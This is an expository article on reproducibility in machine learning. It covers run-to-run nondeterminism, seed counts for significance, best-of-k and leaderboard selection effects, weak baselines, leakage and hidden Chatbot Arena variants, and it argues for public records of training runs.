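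Results also depend on software versions. Thinking Machines notes that a calculation that repeats exactly on one setup may give a different value with another version of PyTorch, one of the main frameworks. The training code can change too. The rig developer later corrected a mistake in how the program shrank certain weights, so the current code can't exactly reproduce some older runs.

Moving to another framework can change a result more than any of this. For *CrossedWires* (2021), Zvyagin, Brettin and colleagues trained 1,200 pairs of CIFAR-10 classifiers, one of each pair in PyTorch and the other in TensorFlow, with the same architecture and hyperparameters. PyTorch's version of VGG16, a standard model, had an extra layer that added about 100 million parameters, which the team had to remove to make the architectures match. Accuracy differed by at least five percentage points in 52.3% of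 the pairs. In the most extreme pair, the TensorFlow model scored 78.2% and the PyTorch model 10.0%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Most users would see smaller gaps than these, because the team used a program that searched for the hyperparameters with the widest gap and could try batch sizes from 10 to 10,000. The team also trained each model only once and let each framework draw initial weights by its own default method, so the gaps include ordinary seed variation and different starting points. For VGG16, the best accuracy found anywhere in the search was almost the same in both frameworks, 78.6% in PyTorch and 79.6% in TensorFlow. The main danger is therefore copying a paper's hyperparameters into another framework, as people often do in reimplementations.

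### Different answers from a finished model

A language model can give different answers to the same question without being retrained. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the program normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At a setting called temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

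The answers differ because a server processes requests from many users together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and software libraries split their sums differently for different batch sizes, which can change the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding can decide between them, and every later token depends on that choice. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

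The effect on benchmark scores can be large. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model in which changes to the batch size, the number of GPUs and their generation moved accuracy by up to nine points. Setting a seed does not prevent this, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens, while the numerical differences need a fix in the serving software (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

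### Making runs repeat exactly

Researchers can remove all of this variation if they accept slower training. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, recorded the random values a training program drew, replayed them in a second run and replaced the GPU operations that did not repeat. The second run gave exactly the same results for all seven models they tried. Their colleagues at Huawei were reluctant to simply fix seeds, partly because random variation helps testers find bugs and partly because a fixed seed might lock in a worse model.

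Guaranteeing identical results makes a computation slower, and the slowdown depends on what has to stay the same. The table uses figures collected by Rhyner and colleagues, who measured only the CertiSum figure themselves. Each slowdown is relative to a version without that guarantee.

| System | What stays identical | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, Nvidia's training software | Repeated runs on the same arrangement of GPUs | 2% |
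| Thinking Machines' operations | A model's answers at any batch size | 60–110% |
| CertiSum | Training on different numbers of GPUs and on AMD and Nvidia chips | 12–61% on larger inputs |
| OPEN-1B | Training steps replayed on Nvidia GPUs, ordinary processors and Apple chips | 420–580% |

OPEN-1B is slow because Donaghy and colleagues make every chip add numbers in the same fixed order. CertiSum instead relies on 4-bit numbers having few digits. In 99.2% of the matrix results that Rhyner and colleagues examined, the computer's ordinary number format was precise enough to add the products without rounding, so their order did not matter. CertiSum identifies most of these cases with little computation and recalculates the remaining results exactly. In a test of 200 training steps, an AMD chip and an Nvidia chip produced identical weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4*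 (2026) that it made its training repeatable with minimal loss of speed, mainly to help its engineers find faults.

Repeating a training run exactly lets an auditor check whether a company trained a model on the data it declared. But showing that method B is better than method A still takes several runs of each.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The average of n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n, which measures how far the average is likely to fall from the true mean. The difference between the averages of two methods, with n runs each, has a standard error of √(σ²/n + σ²/n), or σ√(2/n). A gap is conventionally called significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. When each method has only one run, this threshold is 1.96 × √2 × σ, or about 2.77σ.

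Summers and Dinneen studied a CIFAR-10 classifier whose standard deviation across runs was 0.26 points, so two single runs would have to differ by 0.72 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If methods A and B in the invented example varied as much, the reported gain of 0.6 could easily come from the seeds.

A team planning an experiment also wants a good chance of detecting a real gap, usually 80%. The true gap δ must then be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting δ = 2.80σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

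n ≈ 15.7 × (σ/δ)².

The rig logs include 41 runs of one 60-million-parameter model that differed only in their seeds, with a σ of 0.0167 nats. Detecting a gap of 0.01 nats would take 15.7 × 1.67², or about 44 runs per method. A gap that small still matters to people who train language models, because the better model gives the correct token about 1% more probability on average. Because the gap is squared in the formula, detecting one half as large, 0.005 nats, would take about 175 runs per method.

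These run counts are only as accurate as the estimate of σ. Even with 41 runs, the 95% range for σ is about 0.014 to 0.021, which gives 30 to 72 runs per method. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) applies the same calculation to speech recognition and gets 94 runs per configuration for one measure of unequal performance across accents. It treats this result as accurate only to an order of magnitude because the σ comes from six runs.

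A σ measured in one project may also be useless for another. Two more studies report σ for language models. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) covers a model with 50 million parameters, and *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) covers one with 1.5 billion, trained on three separately drawn sets of text. The table applies the formula to a gap of 0.01 nats in each case.

| Parameters | Where σ comes from | σ of the final loss | Runs per method |
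|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* | 0.0027 | 2 |
| 60 million | *rig training logs* | 0.0167 | 44 |
| 125 million | *rig training logs* | 0.0055 | 5 |
| 300 million | *Pre-training under infinite compute* | 0.0082 | 11 |
| 1.5 billion | *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* | 0.0002–0.0032, depending on batch size | 1–2 |

The smallest counts are too low because the formula treats σ as known, and two runs give only a very rough estimate of it. σ also does not fall steadily with size. The two rig models ran on different types and numbers of chips, and the other projects used different data and training recipes.

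The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. Teams commonly choose the hyperparameters once and then repeat the run with new initial weights. These runs share hyperparameters and data, so their scores are correlated. Bouthillier and colleagues show that if the average correlation is ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs is σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k. As k grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero, so the mean of such runs is never more precise than the mean of 1/ρ independent runs. In their experiments, the mean of any number of runs that varied only the initial weights was at most about as precise as the mean of two independent repetitions of the whole experiment. Also varying the data and the other random choices improved the estimate without extra computation.

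Bouthillier and colleagues simulated comparing two methods, A and B, by running each once and accepting A as better if its gain was at least as large as the typical published one. This rule missed about 75% of the real improvements that were large enough to matter, and it accepted a difference that was only noise about 10% of the time. They suggest instead estimating how often A would beat B in a randomly chosen pair of runs, and calling A better only if the data rule out the two being equally likely to win and are compatible with A winning at least 75% of the time. This rule missed about 30% of those improvements and accepted noise about 5% of the time.

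### Models too expensive to train twice

Researchers rarely train a large language model dozens of times to compare two methods. *SPICE* (2026), a study of training spread across many machines, ran each configuration once and spent the money on tuning hyperparameters instead. It cites other recent work that does the same. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) names two comparisons of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that rest on a single run per method. For most of its own models up to 3.1 billion parameters, it used three seeds, and in one case a seed failed outright. With a single run, the researchers might have missed that failure or mistaken it for the normal result.

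A single run can still show which of two settings is better if the gap between them is large enough. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, a batch size of 64 beat a batch size of 32 by about 0.023 nats, while σ was below 0.001 for both. Any one of the three sets of text would have given the same ranking.

For smaller gaps, researchers can use a σ measured on configurations that somebody has repeated. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) repeated its own runs for five tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and pooled the results into a common σ. For its main comparisons, it treated a difference between two single runs as real only if the difference was at least about twice its standard deviation. *SPICE* took its σ from another project, where it was at most 0.011, and so rounded its losses to two decimal places. Rounding avoids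 false precision, but two single runs would still have to differ by about 0.03 to pass the 2.77σ test.

A σ borrowed from an earlier configuration understates the noise if the new configuration is noisier. In one group of rig runs, the median spread between seeds rose from 0.011 nats at a batch size of 16 to 0.068 at 64. The learning rate that appeared best also changed with batch size, but with three seeds the developer could not tell whether the shift was real.

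Another way to compare two methods is to run both with the same seeds and look at the difference within each pair. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether language models learn better if they first train on artificial sequences. The budget allowed one run for most configurations, but an important one was run with three seeds. The ordinary model's average score on a group of benchmarks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gains from the artificial sequences were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so the gain varied less than the scores. On a separate grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so with a single seed the artificial sequences could have appeared either harmful or helpful. Pairing helps only when runs that share a seed stay similar, and they often diverge because training is unstable.

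Benchmark scores can also vary widely when the loss barely changes. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports results from eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Loss on Wikipedia text and scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, were fairly stable. Accuracy on other benchmarks varied widely, even when the models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

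Results can also vary widely between runs that start from an already trained model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) adapted a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The standard deviation between seeds was about 4.4 points of accuracy, larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. Detecting a true gain of five points with 90% power would take about 17 runs of each recipe.

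## How tuning and selection inflate reported gains

The run counts in the previous section apply when a team reports the average of its runs. Many teams report their best run instead. If they also release the code, configuration and seed for that run, anyone can rerun it and get the same number, but that number overstates how well the method usually works. Reported gains also grow when a team tunes its own method more carefully than the baseline, lets test data influence the model, or tries many variants in private and publishes one.

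### The best of several runs

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and their scores follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A team trains A once and B k times, then reports B's best score. If F(x) is the probability that one run scores x or less, the probability that all k independent runs do so is F(x)ᵏ. This probability falls as k grows, so B's reported score tends to rise.

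Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018) calculate in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* that the best of five runs scores on average 1.163σ above the mean, and the best of ten scores 1.539σ above it. For 20 runs, the figure is about 1.87σ. The table converts these figures into points of accuracy for the CIFAR-10 classifier (σ = 0.26) and for a noisier model.

| Runs of B | Average excess of the best run | Gain if σ = 0.26 points | Gain if σ = 0.5 points |
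|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 0.49 | 0.93 |

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, reporting the best of twenty tries adds almost a point on average, even when nothing has really improved. The best of five would nearly account for the 0.6-point gain in the invented example from the first section.

Readers could correct for this if they knew k, but papers seldom reported it. Bajgar and colleagues looked at more than ten papers on one reading-comprehension benchmark and found that most reported only the best model's results, without the number of experiments. Of the 194 papers at ICLR 2017, 174 had a section on experiments, but only 11 used any term related to hypothesis testing.

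Careful teams reduce this inflation by choosing their best run on the validation data and reporting its test score. If ρ is the correlation between validation and test scores, the average excess in the test score is ρ times the figure in the table, with σ measured on the test scores. When ρ is 0.5, the best of 20 runs gains 0.47 points instead of 0.93. In some of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments ρ was almost zero, so choosing by validation score was little better than choosing at random.

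The best of 20 runs may have produced a better model, which benefits people who download its weights, but those who train the method on their own data will get an average run unless they also train it 20 times and keep the best one.

### How the winner depends on the tuning budget

Teams usually change the hyperparameters as well as the seed between runs. This spreads the scores more widely, so the best of k scores rises faster as k grows. Unlike a lucky seed, a better learning rate is an improvement that other people can use, but the size of the reported gain depends on how many settings the team tried.

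Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose that papers report the expected best validation score for each tuning budget. A team that has tried N randomly chosen configurations already has the N scores this requires. Let P(V ≤ v) be the share of those scores that are no higher than v, and P(V < v) the share below v. For a budget of n trials, the estimate is

E(best of n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ],

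where the sum runs over the different scores v. The first term in the brackets is the probability that all n trials score at most v, and the second is the probability that they all score below v. The difference is the probability that the best of the n trials is exactly v.

For example, suppose that four configurations of method A score 79, 80, 80 and 81, and four of method B score 70, 76, 80 and 82. A is easy to tune, while B has a higher top score but often does badly. With a budget of two trials, B's top score of 82 has a weight of 1 − (3/4)², or 7/16. The formula gives the following results.

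| Trials per method | Expected best of A | Expected best of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 77.0 |
| 2 | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| 3 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 81.1 |

A is the better choice for a team that can run only one or two trials, and B is better for a team that can run four. Readers can't see this when a paper reports only the best scores, 81 and 82.

Dodge and colleagues found the same reversal with real models. They tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and a convolutional neural network to grade the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the neural network did better after that. Measuring the budget in trials also favors the neural network, because one of its runs took 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while a logistic regression run took 1.56 seconds on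 an ordinary processor.

Dodge and colleagues also compared ways of using ELMo, a pretrained language model, to classify text. Leaving ELMo out worked best with less than two hours of computing, using it unchanged with about six hours to a day, and training it further with ten days. An earlier paper had recommended using ELMo unchanged, but Dodge and colleagues found this best only in the middle range.

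Dodge and colleagues needed 55 hyperparameter trials, or about 18 days on one graphics processor, before the expected score of a question-answering model matched the published score. In a random sample of 50 papers from the EMNLP 2018 conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, prove that the formula gives too low an estimate on average for any budget above one trial. It treats the n trials as draws with replacement from the N scores, so a draw can repeat the same mediocre score and leave out the best one. They instead average the best score over every set of n different trials. In the example with three trials, this gives 80.8 for A and 81.5 for B, whereas the original formula gives a tie.

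The error is largest when the budget n is close to the number of trials N. In one of Tang and colleagues' simulations with 25 trials per model, the original formula ranked the wrong model first for budgets of 20 to 25. Commonly used 95% confidence intervals for the expected best score, computed from 50 trials, contained the true value only about 70% of the time for a budget of 20. Teams can avoid most of the problem by estimating the expected best score only for budgets well below N.

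### Weak baselines

Dodge and colleagues give a rule for comparing methods with unequal tuning budgets. If the method with less tuning wins, tuning it further will not change the result, but if the method with more tuning wins, either the method or the tuning could be the reason. The second case is usual for a team proposing a new method, which spends weeks adjusting its own method and often copies the baseline's settings from an older paper.

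An early case involved the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997 that dominated language modelling until the late 2010s. Researchers had published a series of newer architectures with better scores. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned the LSTM and several newer rivals with the same kind of automatic search, and the LSTM outperformed them. Dodge and colleagues report that one of the LSTM's scores came after 1,500 rounds of tuning. The earlier papers may have reported their scores honestly, and rerunning their code could have confirmed every one.

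The same problem has recurred with optimizers, the rules that use the slopes of the loss to update a model's weights. AdamW is the usual choice for language models. Since 2023, many papers have proposed replacements that reach the same loss with fewer tokens of training text, and most claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined the AdamW settings used in several of these papers, which came from the GPT-3 recipe. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer no better than a well-tuned AdamW could therefore appear up to twice as fast when compared with AdamW at the GPT-3 settings.

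Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer one hyperparameter at a time and repeated the cycle until the loss stopped improving. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best ones were only about 1.1 times as fast.

Giving every optimizer the same settings would also have been unfair. Lion, one of the alternatives, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks the weights during training) of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing unfinished runs can also mislead, because the ranking of two optimizers often changes as the learning rate falls towards the end of training.

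Even careful benchmarks can disagree. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two refinements of AdamW above Muon, an optimizer that treats each layer's weights as a matrix, but Wen and colleagues found Muon clearly faster. They attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The first study did its most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, which suit a few graphics processors, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens on 128 of Google's chips. Refinements that average out noise help most when batches are small. If this explanation is right, each ranking holds for the hardware its study used, but not in general.

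Some gains do survive a stronger baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tests a version of Muon that keeps the overall size of weight matrices fixed. In Wen and colleagues' setting at 1.2 billion parameters, it reports a speedup of 20–30% over AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon, and the gap grew with longer training. The evidence at 8 billion parameters is weaker. The new optimizer's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose both optimizers' hyperparameters by hand. By the 2.77σ test from the previous section, a gap of 0.04 between two single runs is significant only if σ is below about 0.014.

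*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine groups of settings to tune for a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision. Tuning all of them for every comparison takes a lot of compute, and researchers who find that someone else skipped this tuning have little reason to publish the finding. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 optimizer paper whose baseline was badly tuned. The researcher who discovered this explained it only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a publication about it. Anyone who finds the original paper through a conference website will not see the correction.

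Weak baselines are also common in comparisons between machine learning and older scientific software. Engineers use numerical programs to solve the equations that describe how fluids move, and researchers train models to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 papers claiming that a model beat a standard numerical method in *Weak Baselines and Reporting Biases Lead to Overoptimism in Machine Learning for Fluid-Related Partial Differential Equations*. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some required far more accuracy from the numerical program than from the model, which slowed the program down. A numerical program can run faster on a coarser grid, so a fair test uses an efficient program and holds either accuracy or running time equal.

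Sometimes the neglected baseline is very simple. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) cites a study of 18 algorithms from leading conferences. Only seven could be reproduced, and simple rules of thumb could beat six of those.

### Test data that influences the model

Test data gives an unbiased score only if it plays no part in building or choosing the model. The mildest way to break this rule is to score several variants on the test data and publish the best one. As the previous section showed, the chance error of a score on 10,000 pictures is 0.39 points. If 20 equally good variants had independent errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would appear, on average, 0.73 points better than it is.

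Variants from one team are rarely independent because they tend to fail on the same pictures, and shared errors do not help any one variant beat the others. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) model each variant's score as the sum of a shared part and an individual part. If the correlation between the variants' scores is r, the individual part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − r), and the best of 20 variants scores 1.87σ√(1 − r) above the average. In the picture example, that is 0.54 points when r is 0.46 and 0.23 points when r is 0.90.

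Yang and Chen calculated both of these correlations for one family of five language models. Counting every test question equally gave 0.90. The leaderboard they studied instead averages benchmark scores, so each benchmark counts equally however few questions it has. In their two-benchmark example, 1,319 mathematics problems made up 8.6% of the questions but caused about 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the models' results agreed much less on those problems. The correlation between the models' average scores was 0.46, so an auditor who used 0.90 would have underestimated how much a team can raise its score by trying variants.

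A more serious breach is leakage, in which information from the test data enters training. If 5% of the test pictures also appear in the training data, and the model labels all of those correctly but only 80% of the rest, it scores 81%. The extra point doesn't reflect better performance on new pictures. Leakage can also be subtler. A researcher may fill in missing values using averages over the whole dataset before dividing it, or include a measurement that doctors take only after making the diagnosis the model is meant to predict.

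Rerunning the original script repeats any data leakage in it. In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 scientific fields that used machine learning. In their case study on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, but the advantage largely disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a more recent count of 648 papers. These counts cover only fields where someone has looked for leakage, and they do not give the share of papers that have it.

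### The top of a leaderboard

A leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark score, creates a best-of-k problem even if every entrant submits only one model and never sees the test data. The top model is usually both good and lucky, so its score tends to overstate its true performance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much picking the top entry inflates its score on 14 language model benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software problems. It had 500 tasks and 173 entries, two of which tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues drew 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, ranked all the entries on that sample, and recorded how much higher the winner scored on the sample than on all 500 tasks. They averaged this difference over 5,000 draws and multiplied it by √(268/500),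 because scores on a larger set of tasks are less noisy. The result was 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries are in a leading group that can't be reliably ranked using the benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for picking the highest score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Xu and colleagues tested this correction by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring the winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

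The correction assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work people care about. The inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

Yang and Chen tested 394 claims that a model on a leaderboard of openly available models was better than a neighbour in the ranking. In 391 cases, the gap was too small to be significant, even assuming each team had trained only the model it submitted. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the size needed for significance.

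For the few remaining claims, they asked how many hidden variants a team could have tried before the evidence no longer supported its claim. One third-place claim was no longer supported if the team had tried three or more. Another claim, with a gap of 3.01 standard errors, held up under every adjustment they showed. Outsiders cannot see how many variants a team tried or how similar they were, so the method gives a range of answers and cannot settle whether any particular team's claim holds.

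### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders could count some of the hidden variants on one leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena). It shows users answers from two anonymous language models and asks which is better. It then converts the votes into ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million votes and 243 models and found that some companies tested many versions of a model anonymously but published the rating of only one. Meta tested 27 in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Google tested ten between January and March, and no academic laboratory appeared to test any. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

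To see how much a second try could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the effect of testing more variants, but their paper reports the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

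Arena replied that the simulation did not reflect its own data, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily. It estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports a figure of about that size. With evenly matched opponents, a rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of about 6 points from chance alone, so the best of 50 equal models would score about 14 points above their average. Arena also noted that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. The reported margins were about 20 points either way, so two copies of one model would typically differ by about 12 points, and a gap of 17 is not unusual.

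Singh and colleagues object that some companies can choose which ratings to publish, but this defence only answers the charge that the ratings are faulty. A company that sees two ratings for the same model and publishes the higher one benefits from ordinary noise. The software developer Simon Willison criticised an earlier statement by Arena for leaving out this point. When variants really differ, the chosen one may deserve its higher rating, but its advantage might come from a style that Arena's voters like and might not carry over to other work.

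Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the test prompts. When they raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this result does not show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge.

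LMArena maintained that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed. Even so, its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025 said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. In September, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena replaced this with a "preliminary" label for any model that had been tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants.

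Fresh votes dilute the noise that helped a variant win, but if Arena keeps the earlier votes in the rating, an 11-point gain from noise in 3,000 votes would still be about 7 points after another 2,000. Singh and colleagues had asked for stronger measures, including a limit of about three variants at a time and permanent publication of every score. Under its policy of April 30, 2026, Arena still lets developers test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw a model during the test. Arena also sells model evaluations, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026.

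## The argument for sharing run records, premise by premise

Readers can correct for lucky seeds, weak baselines and hidden variants only if they know which runs a team made, and papers rarely contain this information. Blockeel and Vanschoren (2007), in *Experiment Databases*, proposed that researchers store their experiments in public databases, in enough detail for others to repeat them and search them for patterns. Vanschoren, Blockeel and colleagues (2012), in *Experiment databases*, extended the proposal to results from many laboratories. Their case rests on five premises:

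1. A published paper leaves out details that people need to repeat or interpret its results.
2. A stored run record can keep those details.
3. Other people can check a published result against the record.
4. Pooled records can answer questions that no single paper can.
5. Researchers will supply complete records.

The first two premises are well supported. The fifth has the least evidence, and a database that relies on many contributors cannot work unless it is true.

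### What papers leave out

Blockeel and Vanschoren complained that papers describe algorithms only in outline, often without the exact implementation, and do not always give the parameter values or explain how the researchers chose them. They blamed page limits. Some missing details, such as the learning rate or library version, matter for repeating a run, while others, such as the number of runs from which the team chose its best, matter only for interpreting it.

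Authors can now put details in online appendices, so page limits no longer explain most omissions. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 240 papers from leading conferences on language processing, all of which reported using graphics processors, to find out how much computing each had used. Some papers gave the duration of training, and others gave the number of runs or tokens. Converting these figures into a common unit, such as hours of processor time, generally required extra assumptions. The study instead used the type and number of processors, which measure how much computing capacity a team had but not how much it used.

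Papers that don't mention their hardware probably report even less. These 240 papers had room for the missing numbers but no common form for reporting them. A database with fixed fields would provide one.

### What a record has to hold

Blockeel and Vanschoren wanted records precise enough to fully determine the outcome of an experiment. Each record would include the program's name and version, a link to its code, the operating system, every parameter value, the dataset and any changes to it, the evaluation method, and the exact function that computes the score. They counted the random seed as a parameter and assumed that a program with all its parameters fixed always gives the same output.

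That assumption was reasonable for their own database, which held results from standard classifiers in Weka, a widely used software collection. It doesn't hold for neural networks on parallel chips, where hardware can matter as much as the seed, as in the *rig training logs*. Blockeel and Vanschoren recorded the machine, but mainly so that people could compare running times. A record of a modern training run needs more information, as the table shows.

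| What a record needs | Why | In the *rig training logs* |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the training program | Later corrections can change the result | Hashes of the recipe and configuration |
| Architecture and hyperparameters | They define the method under test | A results file for each run |
| Seed | It sets the initial weights and the order of the data | The run's name |
| Hardware | The number and type of chips affect rounding | The results file, and a one-line summary of each run |
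| Measurements over time | They show whether training was stable | A log of the loss, learning rate and gradient size at every step, and another with statistics for each layer |
| Final evaluation | Different test data or scoring gives a different number | A file with the loss on text kept out of training |
| Individual predictions | People can compute new scores from them | Not in the layout |

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anybody edits the file. When the developer was training a 60-million-parameter model with many seeds to measure the noise between runs, hashes revealed that the run with seed 1369 had used an altered copy of the training script. The developer excluded it, and the remaining 41 runs at that size all had the same hashes. In a plain folder of loss curves, that run would have looked like one more seed, and the developer would have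 counted the effect of the altered script as noise.

A second case shows why a link to the current code is not enough. Weight decay is supposed to shrink a model's weights but not its biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. The rig program selected which arrays of numbers to shrink by counting their dimensions. Some of its models contain eight small sub-networks, called experts. The program stored the biases of all the experts together in two-dimensional arrays, so it shrank them by mistake. The developer has fixed this and expects the numerical difference to be minor, but the corrected program can't exactly repeat the older runs, including all those that measured the noise between seeds.

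The dataset's description identifies the code change and lists the studies that predate it. Somebody who reran an old configuration with the new program would get a slightly different loss and, without this note, would probably blame the hardware. The stored results are still accurate measurements of what the old program did.

The logs also have gaps. For one run of a 500-million-parameter model, somebody deleted a log file while the program was writing to it, and the program never produced a results file. The loss curve survives, but nobody can place it on a chart because nothing records the settings that produced it. Three other runs have layer statistics only from step 1,920 on. The developer kept these statistics in separate files marked as partial so that no program would read them as complete.

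Even people who care about records often leave gaps in them. *ReuScope* (2026) audits how researchers reused data in a medical-imaging competition. For some runs, its own records give the type of processor but not how many were used, and for others they give neither. They list software versions once for the main set of experiments instead of for each run, and they omit some preliminary and failed runs. A record can hold all the fields in the table, but people tend to leave some blank unless the training program fills them in automatically.

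Blockeel and Vanschoren advised researchers to store results in as much detail as possible, ideally the prediction for every test example, because anyone can then compute a new score without repeating the experiment. Stored predictions also allow more precise comparisons between models. In the invented example from the first section, method B labels 60 more of the 10,000 test pictures correctly than method A. Suppose only B is right on b pictures and only A on a pictures, so b − a = 60. If the two models were equally good, each of these a + b pictures would be equally likely to favour either one, and b − a would have a standard deviation of √(a + b).

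If the models differ on 400 pictures, the standard deviation is 20 and B's lead is three times as large, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If they differ on 2,000, the standard deviation is about 45 and the lead is only 1.3 times as large. The published accuracies are 81.2% and 80.6% in both cases, so readers need the predictions to tell the two cases apart. This calculation covers only luck in the choice of test pictures, and measuring luck in the seed requires records of several runs.

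### Checking a result against its record

Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that conferences add two checks to peer review. Authors would submit logs of the experiments behind their main claims, and reviewers would compare these with the paper. If this proved workable, conferences could then check how the authors computed their scores.

For the log check, authors would state which experiment in the paper the log matches and give the dataset size, the processor load, the number of parameters and an estimate of the computation. They would also supply the training settings, the loss over time and the final scores. This list is shorter than the table above and omits the versions of the code and software libraries, so a reviewer could compare the log with the paper but might not be able to repeat the run from it.

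Simple arithmetic on a log can reveal a problem. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If a paper reports 90 epochs with 100 images per batch, each epoch should take 500 steps and the whole run 45,000. If the log shows 54,000 steps, the team may have trained on the test images too, since 90 epochs over all 60,000 images would take that many steps. The team may also have trained for 108 epochs on the training images alone, so the reviewer would have to ask.

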